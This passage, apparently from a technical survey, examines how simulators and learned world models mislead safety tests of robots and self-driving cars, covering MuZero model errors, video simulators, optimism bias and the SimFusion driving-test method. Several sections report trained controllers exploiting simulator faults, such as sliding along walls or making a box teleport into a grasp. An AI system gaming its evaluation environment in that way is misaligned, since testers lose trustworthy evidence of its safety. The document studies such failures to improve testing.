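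A cleaner solution is to keep harm separate from reward. *SPiDR* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this by training a robot's controller to maximise reward while keeping a separate measure of harm below a fixed limit. The paper points out that the worst conditions for reward can differ from the worst conditions for harm. For example, a weak motor might be worst for a robot's speed, and a strong one worst for the people around it. A simulator that covers the hard cases for the task may therefore leave out the dangerous ones.

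### The model learned from other policies

A learned model can only learn what mattered in its training data, and that depends on which policy produced the data. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the size of this effect. MuZero plans its moves using a model that it learns while playing. The model has to predict rewards, values and likely moves, but not the next screen, so it can leave out any detail those predictions don't need.

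He and colleagues trained 30 copies of MuZero on Lunar Lander, 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and 30 on Cart Pole, in which the player balances a pole on a cart. In the versions they used, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so they could compare the reward the model predicted for any sequence of actions with the reward the game would actually give.

MuZero's model was very accurate over short stretches for the policy that had collected the training data, but its errors grew as it predicted further ahead, up to ten steps (five in Breakout). The researchers then tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The model's errors were larger for sequences that MuZero's own policy was less likely to choose.

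They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the policy from another, which is like testing a software update in a simulator built for the old version. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. Early models made large errors about later policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was less clear in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

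MuZero plays well despite this because its planner favours moves to which its policy already gives high probability, and the model is most accurate for those moves. When He and colleagues removed that guidance, planning in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than planning with the true rules. A safety tester can't add such guidance, because the system under test has to choose its own actions.

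*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) uses a small grid world to show how a model's predictions can come to depend on the policy followed during training. One of the paper's models predicts where an agent will be after two steps, given only its current position and next action. Because the second action is not an input, the prediction depends on what the agent usually did at that point in training.

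Each agent first earned 4 points for reaching one exit and 2 for reaching the other. The researchers then cut the 4 points to 1 and let the agent practise only near that exit. An agent with a one-step model worked out that it should now head for the other exit. An agent with a two-step model had learned the original task equally well, but after the change it mostly moved back and forth and reached neither exit.

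A driving simulator that generated half a second of video from only the car's first command would have the same fault. The simulator in *OmniDreams* avoids it by taking the car's path for the whole chunk of video as input, but this makes reactions slower.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a version of the simulation lemma in which error comes from two sources, the model's inaccuracy on its training data and the difference between the policy that collected those data and the policy being evaluated. A low error on recorded drives therefore supports conclusions about drivers like those recorded, but is much weaker evidence about a driver who behaves differently.

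The MuZero experiments used simple games and short predictions, and He and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to other kinds of model. They suspect, but didn't test, that models which also predict observations generalise better when data are scarce, because they get more information from each example.

### The system under test finds the simulator's mistakes

A simulator that is accurate in almost all conditions can still give the wrong verdict if the system under test spends its time in the conditions where the simulator is inaccurate. This can happen by accident, when a new controller drives faster than any in the data. Training can also cause it, because a controller trained in a simulator tends to use faults that make its task easier.

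In Habitat, a simulator for robots that find their way around buildings, a robot that hit an obstacle slid along it instead of stopping. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) compares how nine navigation models performed in Habitat and on a real robot, and finds that the simulated scores predicted the real ones poorly. One cause was that the models had learned to drive into obstacles and slide along them, on paths that appeared to pass through walls. Turning sliding off improved the simulator's predictions.

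Collisions were useful to the models in the simulator but would have been failures on a real robot. Anyone who judged the models only by whether they reached their destination would have passed some that routinely ran into things.

The sliding fault persisted after it was discovered. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that Habitat still allows sliding by default, although researchers commonly turn it off. The paper examined several public codebases and found one, FGPrompt, that left the setting on. Running the code confirmed that FGPrompt both trained and tested its agents with sliding.

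A controller trained in a learned simulator can exploit the simulator's errors. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot's controller practised grasping and lifting a box in a learned world model. It learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, which made the simulated box teleport into its grasp. The researchers ran this controller on the real robot, recorded what happened, and used the recordings to correct the model.

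*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a robot arm missed a cube but the world model predicted that the cube would stick to it. A better planner couldn't fix this, because the plan was good according to the model. The researchers retrained the model on runs by the deployed planner, including its failures, and then retrained the planner. On the harder version of the task, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The researchers add that nobody yet knows how to predict when the problem will come back.

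Models can make this mistake even when no controller exploits it. *DreamTrue* (2026) tests video world models on 240 recorded action sequences from four robot policies and compares the predicted outcomes with those in a physics simulator. For the baseline models, the predicted success rate was roughly 0.919 times the true rate plus 0.087. A policy that never succeeded would therefore appear to succeed about 8.7% of the time, while one that always succeeded would get about the right score. Nearly all of the error came from missed failures, because the models showed failed grasps as completed. A new training method cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

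Testing a system in the simulator that trained it is the riskiest case, but using a different simulator doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a company builds 50 versions of a controller, tests them all in one simulator and releases the one with the best score. That version is more likely than the others to have faults the simulator doesn't show, because such faults didn't lower its score.

### The simulator leaves out a physical effect

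As and colleagues measured what happens when a controller encounters an effect that was missing from its training simulator. In one task, a small car must reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving the arena. The task scores each collision by the car's kinetic energy, so ramming an obstacle counts for more than touching it. The training simulator uses a bicycle model that leaves out the forces between the tyres and the ground. The test simulator adds those forces and a more detailed motor model.

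The researchers compared four ways of training the controller, each with five random seeds:

- Nominal training uses one fixed simulator.
- Domain randomisation, a standard technique in robotics, varies physical parameters from run to run so that the controller learns to cope with a range of cars.
- RAMU, an earlier method, trains a controller to withstand errors in the simulator's physics.
- SPiDR runs several versions of the simulator from the same state with the same action and measures how much their predictions differ. It adds this disagreement, times a constant $\lambda$, to the cost. The controller therefore learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree.

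In the car task, only SPiDR kept the cost within the limit once the tyre forces were present. Nominal training and domain randomisation also exceeded the limit in all five other simulated tasks, where the test changed properties such as friction, mass or the length of a robot's torso.

The car's controllers still broke the limit when As and colleagues trained them under a wider range of conditions, widening the range of the throttle parameter in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. A likely reason is that the simulator has no equation for tyre slip, so no throttle setting can produce it.

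The results on real machines were similar. Each controller ran five times on a remote-controlled car and ten times on a four-legged robot, where the safety limit applied to how often a joint came too close to the end of its range. Controllers trained with domain randomisation stayed within the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. Those trained with SPiDR, with a suitable $\lambda$, stayed within it in both.

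The researchers also tried the simpler precaution of setting a stricter limit for the car in simulation than in reality. A simulated limit of zero lowered the real cost, but the training algorithm never reached zero in simulation, and the car still broke the real limit.

For a tester, the domain-randomisation results are missed failures, because controllers that passed in the simple simulator failed on the real machines. The results don't show how much of the gap between simulated and real performance comes from the missing physics alone, since the controllers had also trained in the simple simulator and may have adapted to its faults. A controller trained elsewhere might show a smaller gap.

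### Building a simulation that errs on the safe side

Designers can keep a reduced simulation from missing failures by choosing only simplifications that make the environment look more dangerous than it is. A pass can then be trusted, and only failures need to be checked again. This is the best answer to the problems above, and it comes from formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs and circuits.

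In over-approximation, the designers merge several states and let the merged state do anything that any of its members could do. Every run of the detailed model then has a counterpart in the reduced one. If no run of the reduced model ends in a crash, no run of the detailed model can either, so there are no missed failures. But the reduced model also allows runs that combine steps from different members. Some of these runs are impossible in the detailed model, and those that end in a crash are spurious failures.

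Suppose the braking car is again doing 50 km/h with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, and the detailed model contains two situations: rain, with a wet road and prompt perception, and low sun, with a dry road and a half-second delay in perception. The car stops in time in both. A reduced model that merges the two allows either road condition with either perception speed. The car hits the pedestrian when the road is wet and perception is slow, so the reduced model includes a failure that can't happen in the detailed model.

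Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000, removes such failures automatically:

1. Build a coarse over-approximation of the detailed model.
2. Check whether any of its runs ends in harm. If none does, the detailed model is safe, and the work is finished.
3. If one does, try to reproduce that run in the detailed model. If this works, the failure is genuine.
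4. If it doesn't, find the merged states that made the impossible run possible, split them, and return to step 2.

For the car, step 3 finds no situation with both a wet road and slow perception. Step 4 separates rain from low sun, and the next check finds no collision. The method restores detail only where the verdict depends on it, so it may never need to restore the rest.

The guarantee covers only what the detailed model includes, and that model may itself leave something out. It also doesn't directly show how often failures occur. Designers can over-approximate probabilities as well, but this gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, which may be too high to be useful. If they know only that each step carries an additional crash risk of up to one in 10,000, they must allow for a 9.5% risk over 1,000 steps, the same figure as before.

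Merely running a learned policy in such a model doesn't provide the guarantee, which depends on checking every run the model allows. Suppose the reduced model permits any perception delay from zero to half a second and any braking strength between the wet and dry values. A full check includes the worst combination and finds the collision. A tester who draws both values evenly at random would see a collision in about 6% of runs, and more often than not would see none in a batch of ten. The 6% figure isn't an estimate of the real failure rate either, because the ranges don't show how often each value occurs on the road.

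Merged states are harder to check when the system includes a neural network. A merged state stands for many situations, but a simulator can show the network only one image at a time, so each run tests only one of them. To cover them all, the verifier would have to work out every action the network might take on any image those situations allow. This is much harder than running the network, and a rough answer might have to include almost any action, which would make every situation look unsafe.

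Testers can't make up for missing detail by simulating only the worst physical conditions, because a learned policy may adapt to them. If every simulated road is wet, a car that recognises rain and slows down could pass every test and still hit somebody while driving faster on a dry road.

SPiDR is a compromise between a proof and ordinary testing. As and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the real cost of a policy $\pi$ satisfies

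$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}\left[C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(s,a)\right].$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart the simulated and real next states are, averaged over the situations the policy meets in simulation, and $L$ is the most that the expected future cost can change between neighbouring states. The inequality holds for any fixed policy, so a tester could in principle use it to calculate an upper limit on the real cost from the simulated one.

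Nobody knows $D$ or $L$ without data from the real system. SPiDR replaces them with the disagreement between simulators, and the proof that this is large enough assumes that the real system is close to the simulated ones. If every simulator leaves out tyre forces, their predictions can agree and still be wrong. SPiDR worked on the car anyway, probably because its penalty led to slower driving, which also makes tyres less likely to slip. The penalty was larger than the actual gap in cost in all six simulated tasks, but only barely for a walking humanoid.

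The result also depends on $\lambda$, which sets the size of the safety margin. As and colleagues recommend starting on the real robot with the largest value in a plausible range, then lowering $\lambda$ until the measured cost approaches the limit. The method can therefore be safe from the first run if the initial value is large enough, but finding out how far $\lambda$ can safely be lowered takes real trials.

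## Do learned video simulators predict what robots do in reality?

Any bound on a simulator's error depends on how much the simulator differs from reality, and nobody can calculate that difference for a learned video model. Researchers can still measure its effects by running the same robot policies in generated video and on real robots. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team did this in December 2025, with eight versions of a policy and more than 1,600 real trials.

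### The Veo study

Choromanski and colleagues worked with ALOHA 2, a robot with two arms at a table and four cameras: one overhead, one at the side and one on each wrist. Their simulator is Veo 2, a general video generator that they trained further on robot recordings. Given the current camera images and a planned sequence of arm positions, it generates the images that should follow. It produces the four views as tiles of one picture, which helps keep them consistent.

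In each test, the policy receives the four images and a written instruction, such as to put a snack bar in the pocket of a lunch bag. It plans one second of movement at a time, the video model predicts the resulting images, and the policy continues from those. A person then watches the eight-second video and marks it as a success or a failure. The eight policies were versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, which turns images and instructions directly into arm movements. The team used five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some of the instructions had typing errors or were in another language.

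Choromanski and colleagues compared predicted and real success rates using two measures. One is the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}},$$

where $x_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, $y_i$ is the predicted one, and the bars mark averages. It equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The other is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies:

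$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} \; |x_i - x_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the simulator misorders } i \text{ and } j].$$

This metric is based on the pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real performance among the misranked pairs that include that policy, then averages these gaps over all policies. A perfect score is zero.

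Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real trials, and the simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. It ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 5 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. The correlation is 0.91. Both scores look good even though every prediction is 20 to 30 points too low, because neither measures how far the predicted rates are from the real ones.

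In the study, the simulator ranked the eight policies accurately in ordinary scenes. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real success rates but were too low. If each policy tried each of the 80 combinations once, a real success rate measured near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so even the real trials can't reliably rank two policies with nearly equal success rates.

### Scenes the robot had not met before

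The team also wanted to know whether the simulator could predict performance in unfamiliar scenes without anyone having to build them. Its method had three steps:

1. An image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, changes the overhead photograph, for example by adding a toy.
2. Another fine-tuned version of Veo generates matching pictures for the other three cameras.
3. The policy runs in the simulator from this altered starting point.

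To check the predictions, the researchers recreated the altered scenes with real objects and ran five of the policies on the real robot.

The researchers made four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would reduce performance least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. These predictions agreed with the real trials, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. An MMRV of 0.06 would result, for instance, if the simulator ranked two conditions in the wrong order and their real success rates differed by 12 points.

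These figures cover only four conditions for one policy. Four pairs of unrelated random numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence. The predicted success rates were again too low.

The simulator also did well at comparing the five policies when the change was a cloth or a toy. All five policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to predict. The videos did show one reason for the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, a more familiar object. A developer can act on that even if the predicted success rate is wrong.

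### Searching for dangerous behaviour

Choromanski and colleagues then used the simulator for red teaming, which means deliberately looking for harmful behaviour. They generated pairs of a tabletop image and a request, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that can also read images, to filter them. A pair had to meet three conditions:

- The scene contains something hazardous, such as a knife or a full glass.
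- Working out the safe action requires both the image and the request.
- Something is left open, such as which object to take, where to put it or how to hold it, or a person is within the robot's reach.

They left out obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate filter can reject those without running a simulation.

In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The simulated robot reached for the block and touched the hand. In another, the robot was told to close a laptop and did so without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The researchers staged both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved as predicted.

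This shows that a video simulator can find real hazards before anybody builds the scene, but not how many hazards it misses. Suppose a robot would really do something dangerous in 100 of the generated scenes, and the simulator shows the danger in 20. Tests with props could confirm all 20 while the other 80 hazards stay hidden. Measuring how many hazards the simulator misses would require real trials of scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely, like the track tests of apparently safe cases that exposed a near miss with a self-driving car. The study also gives examples of hazards but not the number of scenes tried, so it doesn't show how often the simulator raises a false alarm.

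Both confirmed hazards depend mainly on where the arm goes, so the simulator didn't have to predict whether the screen would crack or how hard the gripper would press on the hand. That probably made the hazards easier to find, because the model is weakest at simulating contact. Choromanski and colleagues report that it has difficulty with contact, particularly with small objects, and they show a video in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. An artefact like this could cause the simulator to miss a real hazard or show one that doesn't exist.

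The eight-second limit also matters because agreement may not carry over to longer runs, and a robot may do something harmful only after a minute of work. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which draws on 324,000 robot videos scored by people, tracks several video models over 40 seconds. The accuracy of one of them, Stable Video Diffusion, fell from 14.1 decibels in the first eight seconds to 8.7 in the next eight. A model with added memory started at 19.8 and fell only to 17.0. Some models that made convincing short clips later failed to keep the viewpoint or the identity of objects consistent.

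### A correlation of 0.989

The Veo team scored every video by hand, which limits how many runs are practical. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) automated the scoring and lengthened the runs to 30 seconds. Its simulator needs four denoising steps, and GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, scores the videos. The study tested eight publicly available policies from the starting images of real trials in RoboArena, a benchmark that ranks policies by their performance on physical robots.

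Over 4,186 runs, the simulated scores correlated with the real leaderboard at 0.989. The whole evaluation took 100 hours on H100 GPUs, including the compute for the policies. That is about 2.9 GPU-seconds per simulated second, which is low for generated video.

The scoring method contributed to this result. In the simulator, objects often fall apart or change shape once the robot touches them. Counting all these runs as failures would penalize the policy for the simulator's mistakes, so the judge scores each run from 0 to 5, with partial credit for how far the robot got before the video broke down. When Jeon and colleagues used plain success rates instead, the correlation dropped to 0.901.

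Partial credit is useful for comparing how capable policies are, but less useful for assessing safety, because robots usually do damage at or after contact, and a run that breaks down at contact can't show that damage. The judge was also too generous. In about 100 runs that people also scored, it gave roughly one point more than they did on average, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed. Adding the same extra point to every policy's score would not change the correlation.

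Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like a mine, an operating room, a spacecraft and five other places where robot trials are difficult. The scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard, so the ranking hardly changed. However, nobody ran the robots in a mine to check whether the ranking is right there. The leaderboard comes from the ordinary RoboArena trials, so a simulator that ignored the new surroundings altogether could have matched it just as well.

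### Agreement depends on which policies are compared

A high correlation is easier to get when the policies' true success rates differ a lot. Suppose a simulator's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the expected correlation is $25/\sqrt{25^2 + 5^2}$, or 0.98. If the policies are successive versions of one product, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected correlation for the same simulator is only $3/\sqrt{3^2 + 5^2}$, or 0.51. A developer choosing between two similar versions therefore can't rely on a correlation measured on eight very different policies.

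In their October 2026 survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues warn that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated video.

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) describes the first version of WorldGym, a method that runs robot policies in a video model and uses a language model to judge whether they succeeded. The researchers compared its predictions with results from LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, so the "true" success rates here do not come from real robots. The policy they tested, OpenVLA, had supplied some of the video model's training data. They added random noise to its actions to create unfamiliar policies.

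| Policy and tasks | Success rate in LIBERO | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, Spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| Original policy, Object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| Original policy, Goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| Original policy, Long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| Low noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| Medium noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| High noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The predictions are too low for the original policy and too high for the noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues point out that the order is still right within each group. But with the four groups of tasks weighted equally, the original policy averages 67% in LIBERO and 42% in the video model. The low-noise policy almost always fails in LIBERO but averages 50% in the video model, higher than the original policy. The margins of error are wide enough that this reversal could be chance, but the video model's results did not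 show that the original policy was far better.

The likely explanation is that the video model showed failed attempts as successes. The language model that judged success probably wasn't the main cause, because when given correct footage of failed attempts, it passed none of those from LIBERO and about 5% of those from a real robot.

### Why video models turn failures into successes

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this tendency optimism bias. They changed successful action sequences so that they should fail, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, and checked whether the video model still showed success. They found the bias across the 12 model configurations they tested. They attribute it to robot recordings consisting mostly of successful demonstrations, from which a model can learn that a cup usually ends up in the right place, almost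 regardless of what the arm does.

A video model can look realistic and still fail to show the effects of a robot's actions. *GigaWorld-1* reports that models with steadier backgrounds tended to be worse at evaluating policies, with a correlation of −0.45. For example, a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background but shows no response to the robot's actions.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how many failures a model misses and tried to fix the problem. They altered successful action sequences and ran them in LIBERO to see which failed. Cosmos Policy, a robot model that also predicts how well an attempt will go, gave a success-like score to 79% of 484 failed attempts. It also gave a failing score to 31% of 1,196 successful ones, so it was no better than chance at telling the two apart.

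They then trained the model further on a mixture that included these failures. It now passed 30% of the failed attempts, and a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 74% of the time. But it also rejected 38% of the successful attempts, more than before. Three more training runs gave less improvement, and up to 43% of failures still passed.

In tests with a physical arm moving a cup, Xu and colleagues compared a video model's prediction for each failing sequence with recordings of a real success and a real failure. When the model had extra training on successes alone, its prediction was closer to the success in 27 of 30 cases. When the training data included failures, this fell to 10 or 12, depending on the training run. *ProWorld* (2026) takes a similar approach and gets its failed interactions from a detailed physics simulator, so they don't have to be staged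 on a real robot.

Even a model with almost no average bias can be wrong about individual policies. The retrained model in *DreamTrue* overestimated success by only 0.4 points on average because its overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out, but its predictions were still typically off by about 7 points.

### What these simulators are good enough for

The evidence best supports using video simulators to rank policies by how often they complete a task. Choromanski et al. and Jeon et al. each reproduced a real-world ranking of eight policies. A developer can reasonably use such a simulator to discard clearly weaker versions, as long as the new policies behave much like those already used to check the simulator.

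But a ranking by task success may not be a ranking by safety, and neither study compared how often the policies caused harm.

The simulators are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. A hazard that appears in the video is worth staging with props, and the hand and laptop cases show that some of these hazards are real. A video without a hazard is weak evidence of safety, because the model may show a successful delivery where the real robot would drop the glass.

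The evidence does not support using the simulators to estimate failure rates. Predicted success rates were too low in the Veo study and, for unfamiliar policies, far too high in the study by Quevedo and colleagues, so testers can't apply a standard correction. The test sets are also small. Even in a perfect simulator, 80 runs of a policy without harm would leave a failure rate of up to about 4% plausible. Wu and colleagues point out that a video model can generate a rare accident on request without reliably indicating how likely it is.

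## Do cheap driving simulators miss the failures that expensive ones find?

Testers can only count the failures a simulator misses by rerunning the same scenarios in a more faithful setting. Driving researchers can do this in bulk because they have both simple and detailed simulators and can load the same scenario into each. Sorokin and colleagues did so while developing SimFusion, a method that chooses which of two simulators to use for each scenario.

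They tested two driving systems that also run on real research vehicles. Autoware Mini is a complete system, from obstacle detection to steering, while FrenetiX only plans the car's path. Autoware Mini was tested on the emergency-braking scenario, in which a pedestrian crosses the road, and a "cut-in", in which a slower car moves into Autoware Mini's lane. FrenetiX had to change lanes on a highway with other traffic.

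In the braking scenario, a test failed if the car was still moving within a metre of the pedestrian. In the cut-in scenario, a test failed if the time to collision (how soon the two vehicles would touch at their current speeds) fell below half a second. FrenetiX failed if it came within half a metre of another vehicle or ended up more than two metres from its goal, so some of its failures were missed destinations rather than dangerous driving.

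### What the cheap simulators leave out

The detailed simulators, CARLA for Autoware Mini and BeamNG.tech for FrenetiX, compute sensor data and the forces on the vehicle, which the simpler simulators leave out.

Leaving all this out saves surprisingly little time. A braking test took about 16 seconds in the simpler simulator and 30 in CARLA, so the simpler one was 1.8 times as fast. For FrenetiX, the figures were about 80 seconds and more than five minutes, a factor of four. One likely reason the savings aren't larger is that the driving software has to run in both simulators.

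The most important missing force is friction. A tyre can push against the road only up to a limit,

$$\sqrt{F_x^2 + F_y^2} \le \mu F_z,$$

where $F_x$ and $F_y$ are the forces along and across the tyre, $F_z$ is the load pressing it onto the road, and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. On level ground, a car can therefore slow by at most $\mu g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. From 50 km/h, it needs about 10 metres to stop if $\mu = 1$ and about 55 metres if $\mu = 0.18$, which is roughly an icy road. In a simulator without this limit, the car stops in the same distance on both.

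In *SceneFactory-3D*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how road friction affects simulated traffic when twelve cars approach a lane closure and five of them have to merge. They ran 1,024 such scenes for each learned controller and road condition, changing only the road between matching runs. When the friction coefficient fell from 1 to 0.18, the rate at which vehicles got through dropped by 18%, and the driving risk rose by up to 29%. The slippery patch also affected cars in the unchanged lane, because they had to react to the ones that slid. The comparison took place entirely in simulation, so the size of these effects on a real road is unknown. But Zhu and colleagues note that two widely used fast simulators, Waymax and GPUDrive, have no friction limit, so lowering the friction coefficient would have no effect in them.

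### They agree about passes, not failures

Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a simplified simulator and a detailed one. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

Nearly all the agreement came from scenarios that passed in both simulators. Only 1.7% of scenarios, or about ten of the 592, failed in both. Among the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, the two agreed in at most 7%. Overall agreement is a poor measure here because safe scenarios dominate it. If 80% of scenarios pass in the detailed simulator, a program that always outputs "pass" will agree with it 80% of the time.

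It is less clear which kind of disagreement was more common, because the paper's text says most were missed failures but its precision and recall figures imply most were spurious ones. The searches that followed give better evidence. In each, an evolutionary algorithm looked for dangerous scenarios for a fixed time, between two and a half and six hours. It kept the scenarios that came closest to failure, combined and altered them, and tested the results. The researchers then checked every failure found in the cheap simulators by running it in the detailed ones. The table gives averages over six searches.

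| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 17 confirmed failures in 663 tests | 76 in 360 | 247 in 410 |
| Cut-in | 0 in 613 | 129 in 320 | 177 in 305 |
| Highway lane change | 6 in 273 | 16 in 70 | 44 in 118 |

The searches in the low-fidelity simulators ran about two to four times as many tests as those in CARLA, but found far fewer failures that were confirmed in CARLA. In the cut-in scenario, six low-fidelity searches found no confirmed failures, though the simulators may have shown unconfirmed ones, while every search in CARLA found at least 59. A tester with only a low-fidelity simulator would have had no confirmed evidence that Autoware Mini had trouble with cars cutting in.

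The simulators differ in both perception and vehicle dynamics, so the experiment can't show which omission was responsible. Some of the difference in results may have causes other than missing detail. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* compares three simulators with similar capabilities on a lane-keeping task, and their results also differ. Only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator also occurred in the others. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same driving software stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two.

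At the other extreme, changing a single setting within one simulator may make little difference. Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, varied only the number of updates per simulated second, from 10 to 60. In 92.5% of 1,000 scenarios, the driving score changed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found nothing about the roads or traffic that distinguished the other 7.5%, so testers can't use those features to predict where a lower update rate is safe.

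### How SimFusion chooses a simulator

SimFusion tries to predict where the two simulators will disagree. It first needs some scenarios for which both verdicts are known:

1. The researchers run a set of scenarios in both simulators and label each one "agree" or "disagree".
2. They train a classifier on these labels. Given the parameters of a new scenario $s$, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance, it estimates the probability $C(s)$ that the simulators would agree.
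3. They choose a threshold, which was 0.8 in these experiments.
4. During the search, each new scenario with $C(s) > 0.8$ runs in the cheap simulator, and every other scenario runs in the detailed one.
5. The result, from whichever simulator produced it, guides the choice of the next scenarios.

The classifier only has to predict whether the extra detail would change the verdict, not whether the car will crash. Sorokin and colleagues argue that this is easier to learn than the behaviour of a whole driving system. They compared SimFusion with a more common shortcut, a surrogate model, which predicts a test's score so that the simulator doesn't have to run when the prediction looks reliable. Across the three scenarios, SimFusion found 1.6 times as many confirmed failures as the surrogate method and 2.1 times as many as searching in the detailed simulator alone. In the cut-in scenario, the surrogate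 method found only 88 failures per search, fewer than the detailed simulator alone.

Being able to run more tests explains only part of SimFusion's improvement. In the cut-in scenario, it ran slightly fewer tests than the search that used only the detailed simulator, yet found 38% more failures. In the braking scenario, it ran 14% more tests and found more than three times as many failures. A much larger share of its tests found failures, so it must have been better at choosing which tests to run.

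Most of SimFusion's gain over the detailed simulator seems to come from mixing the two simulators rather than from the classifier that chooses between them. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a random choice, SimFusion found only 17% more failures than the random version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. If the 17% covers both Autoware scenarios, random choice found about 181 failures per search, compared with 102 for the detailed simulator alone and 212 for SimFusion. The same calculation for FrenetiX gives 36, 16 and 44. Random mixing would therefore account for roughly 70% of the gain. The researchers instead conclude that the gains come from learning where detail matters. They also suggest that each simulator steers the search through the same scenarios differently, which might explain why even a random mixture helps.

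The classifier's reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, fit this reading. They were 0.87 for emergency braking and 0.75 for FrenetiX. If "agree" is the label being scored, a rule that always predicted agreement would score about 0.88 on the Autoware scenarios taken together and 0.77 on FrenetiX's. In a small check during the braking searches, the classifier's score fell to 0.74, perhaps because the search had reached more dangerous scenarios than those in the training data.

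A high failure count can also come from finding one failure many times with slightly different values. To check for this, the researchers grouped all the failures by features such as speed and minimum distance. In emergency braking, SimFusion found at least one failure from 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator alone. In the other two scenarios, the figures were 100% against 83% and 88% against 77%. This is better evidence of SimFusion's value than the raw count, but the groups contain only failures that at least one tested method found, so a kind of failure that every method missed would not lower any of the scores.

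### What it saves and what it misses

SimFusion used 3,085 detailed simulations across all its searches, 31% fewer than the 4,500 used by the detailed-only method. That count excludes the 592 detailed runs used to produce its training data, and including them shrinks the reduction to about 18%. The reported search times also exclude the detailed runs that confirmed failures found in the low-fidelity simulator.

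Collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. Spread over six searches, this raised the average time per confirmed failure in the braking scenario from 44 to 62 seconds, still well below the surrogate method's 99. With only one three-hour search, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds for the detailed simulator alone. From the second search on, SimFusion takes less time per failure than the detailed simulator alone, provided the classifier still works. A software update could change where the simulators agree, for example by making the car slower to recognise pedestrians.

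The more serious problem is the failures it misses. Sorokin and colleagues sampled scenarios that had passed in the cheap simulator and had never run in the detailed one, then ran them in the detailed one. In the braking scenario 20% of them failed, and for FrenetiX 16% did. The researchers don't report the sample size, so these percentages may be rough, but they are about what one would expect from a threshold that accepts a 20% chance of disagreement.

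A 20% miss rate is reasonable for someone looking for faults to fix. SimFusion sent about 170 braking tests per search to the simpler simulator. Even if all of them had passed there, that rate would mean about 34 missed failures, compared with the 247 it found. But a one in five chance that a pass is wrong is far too high for someone who wants to sign off particular scenarios as safe. Raising the threshold would lower that chance, but it would also send more scenarios to the detailed simulator and so save less.

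### Earlier ways to combine simulators

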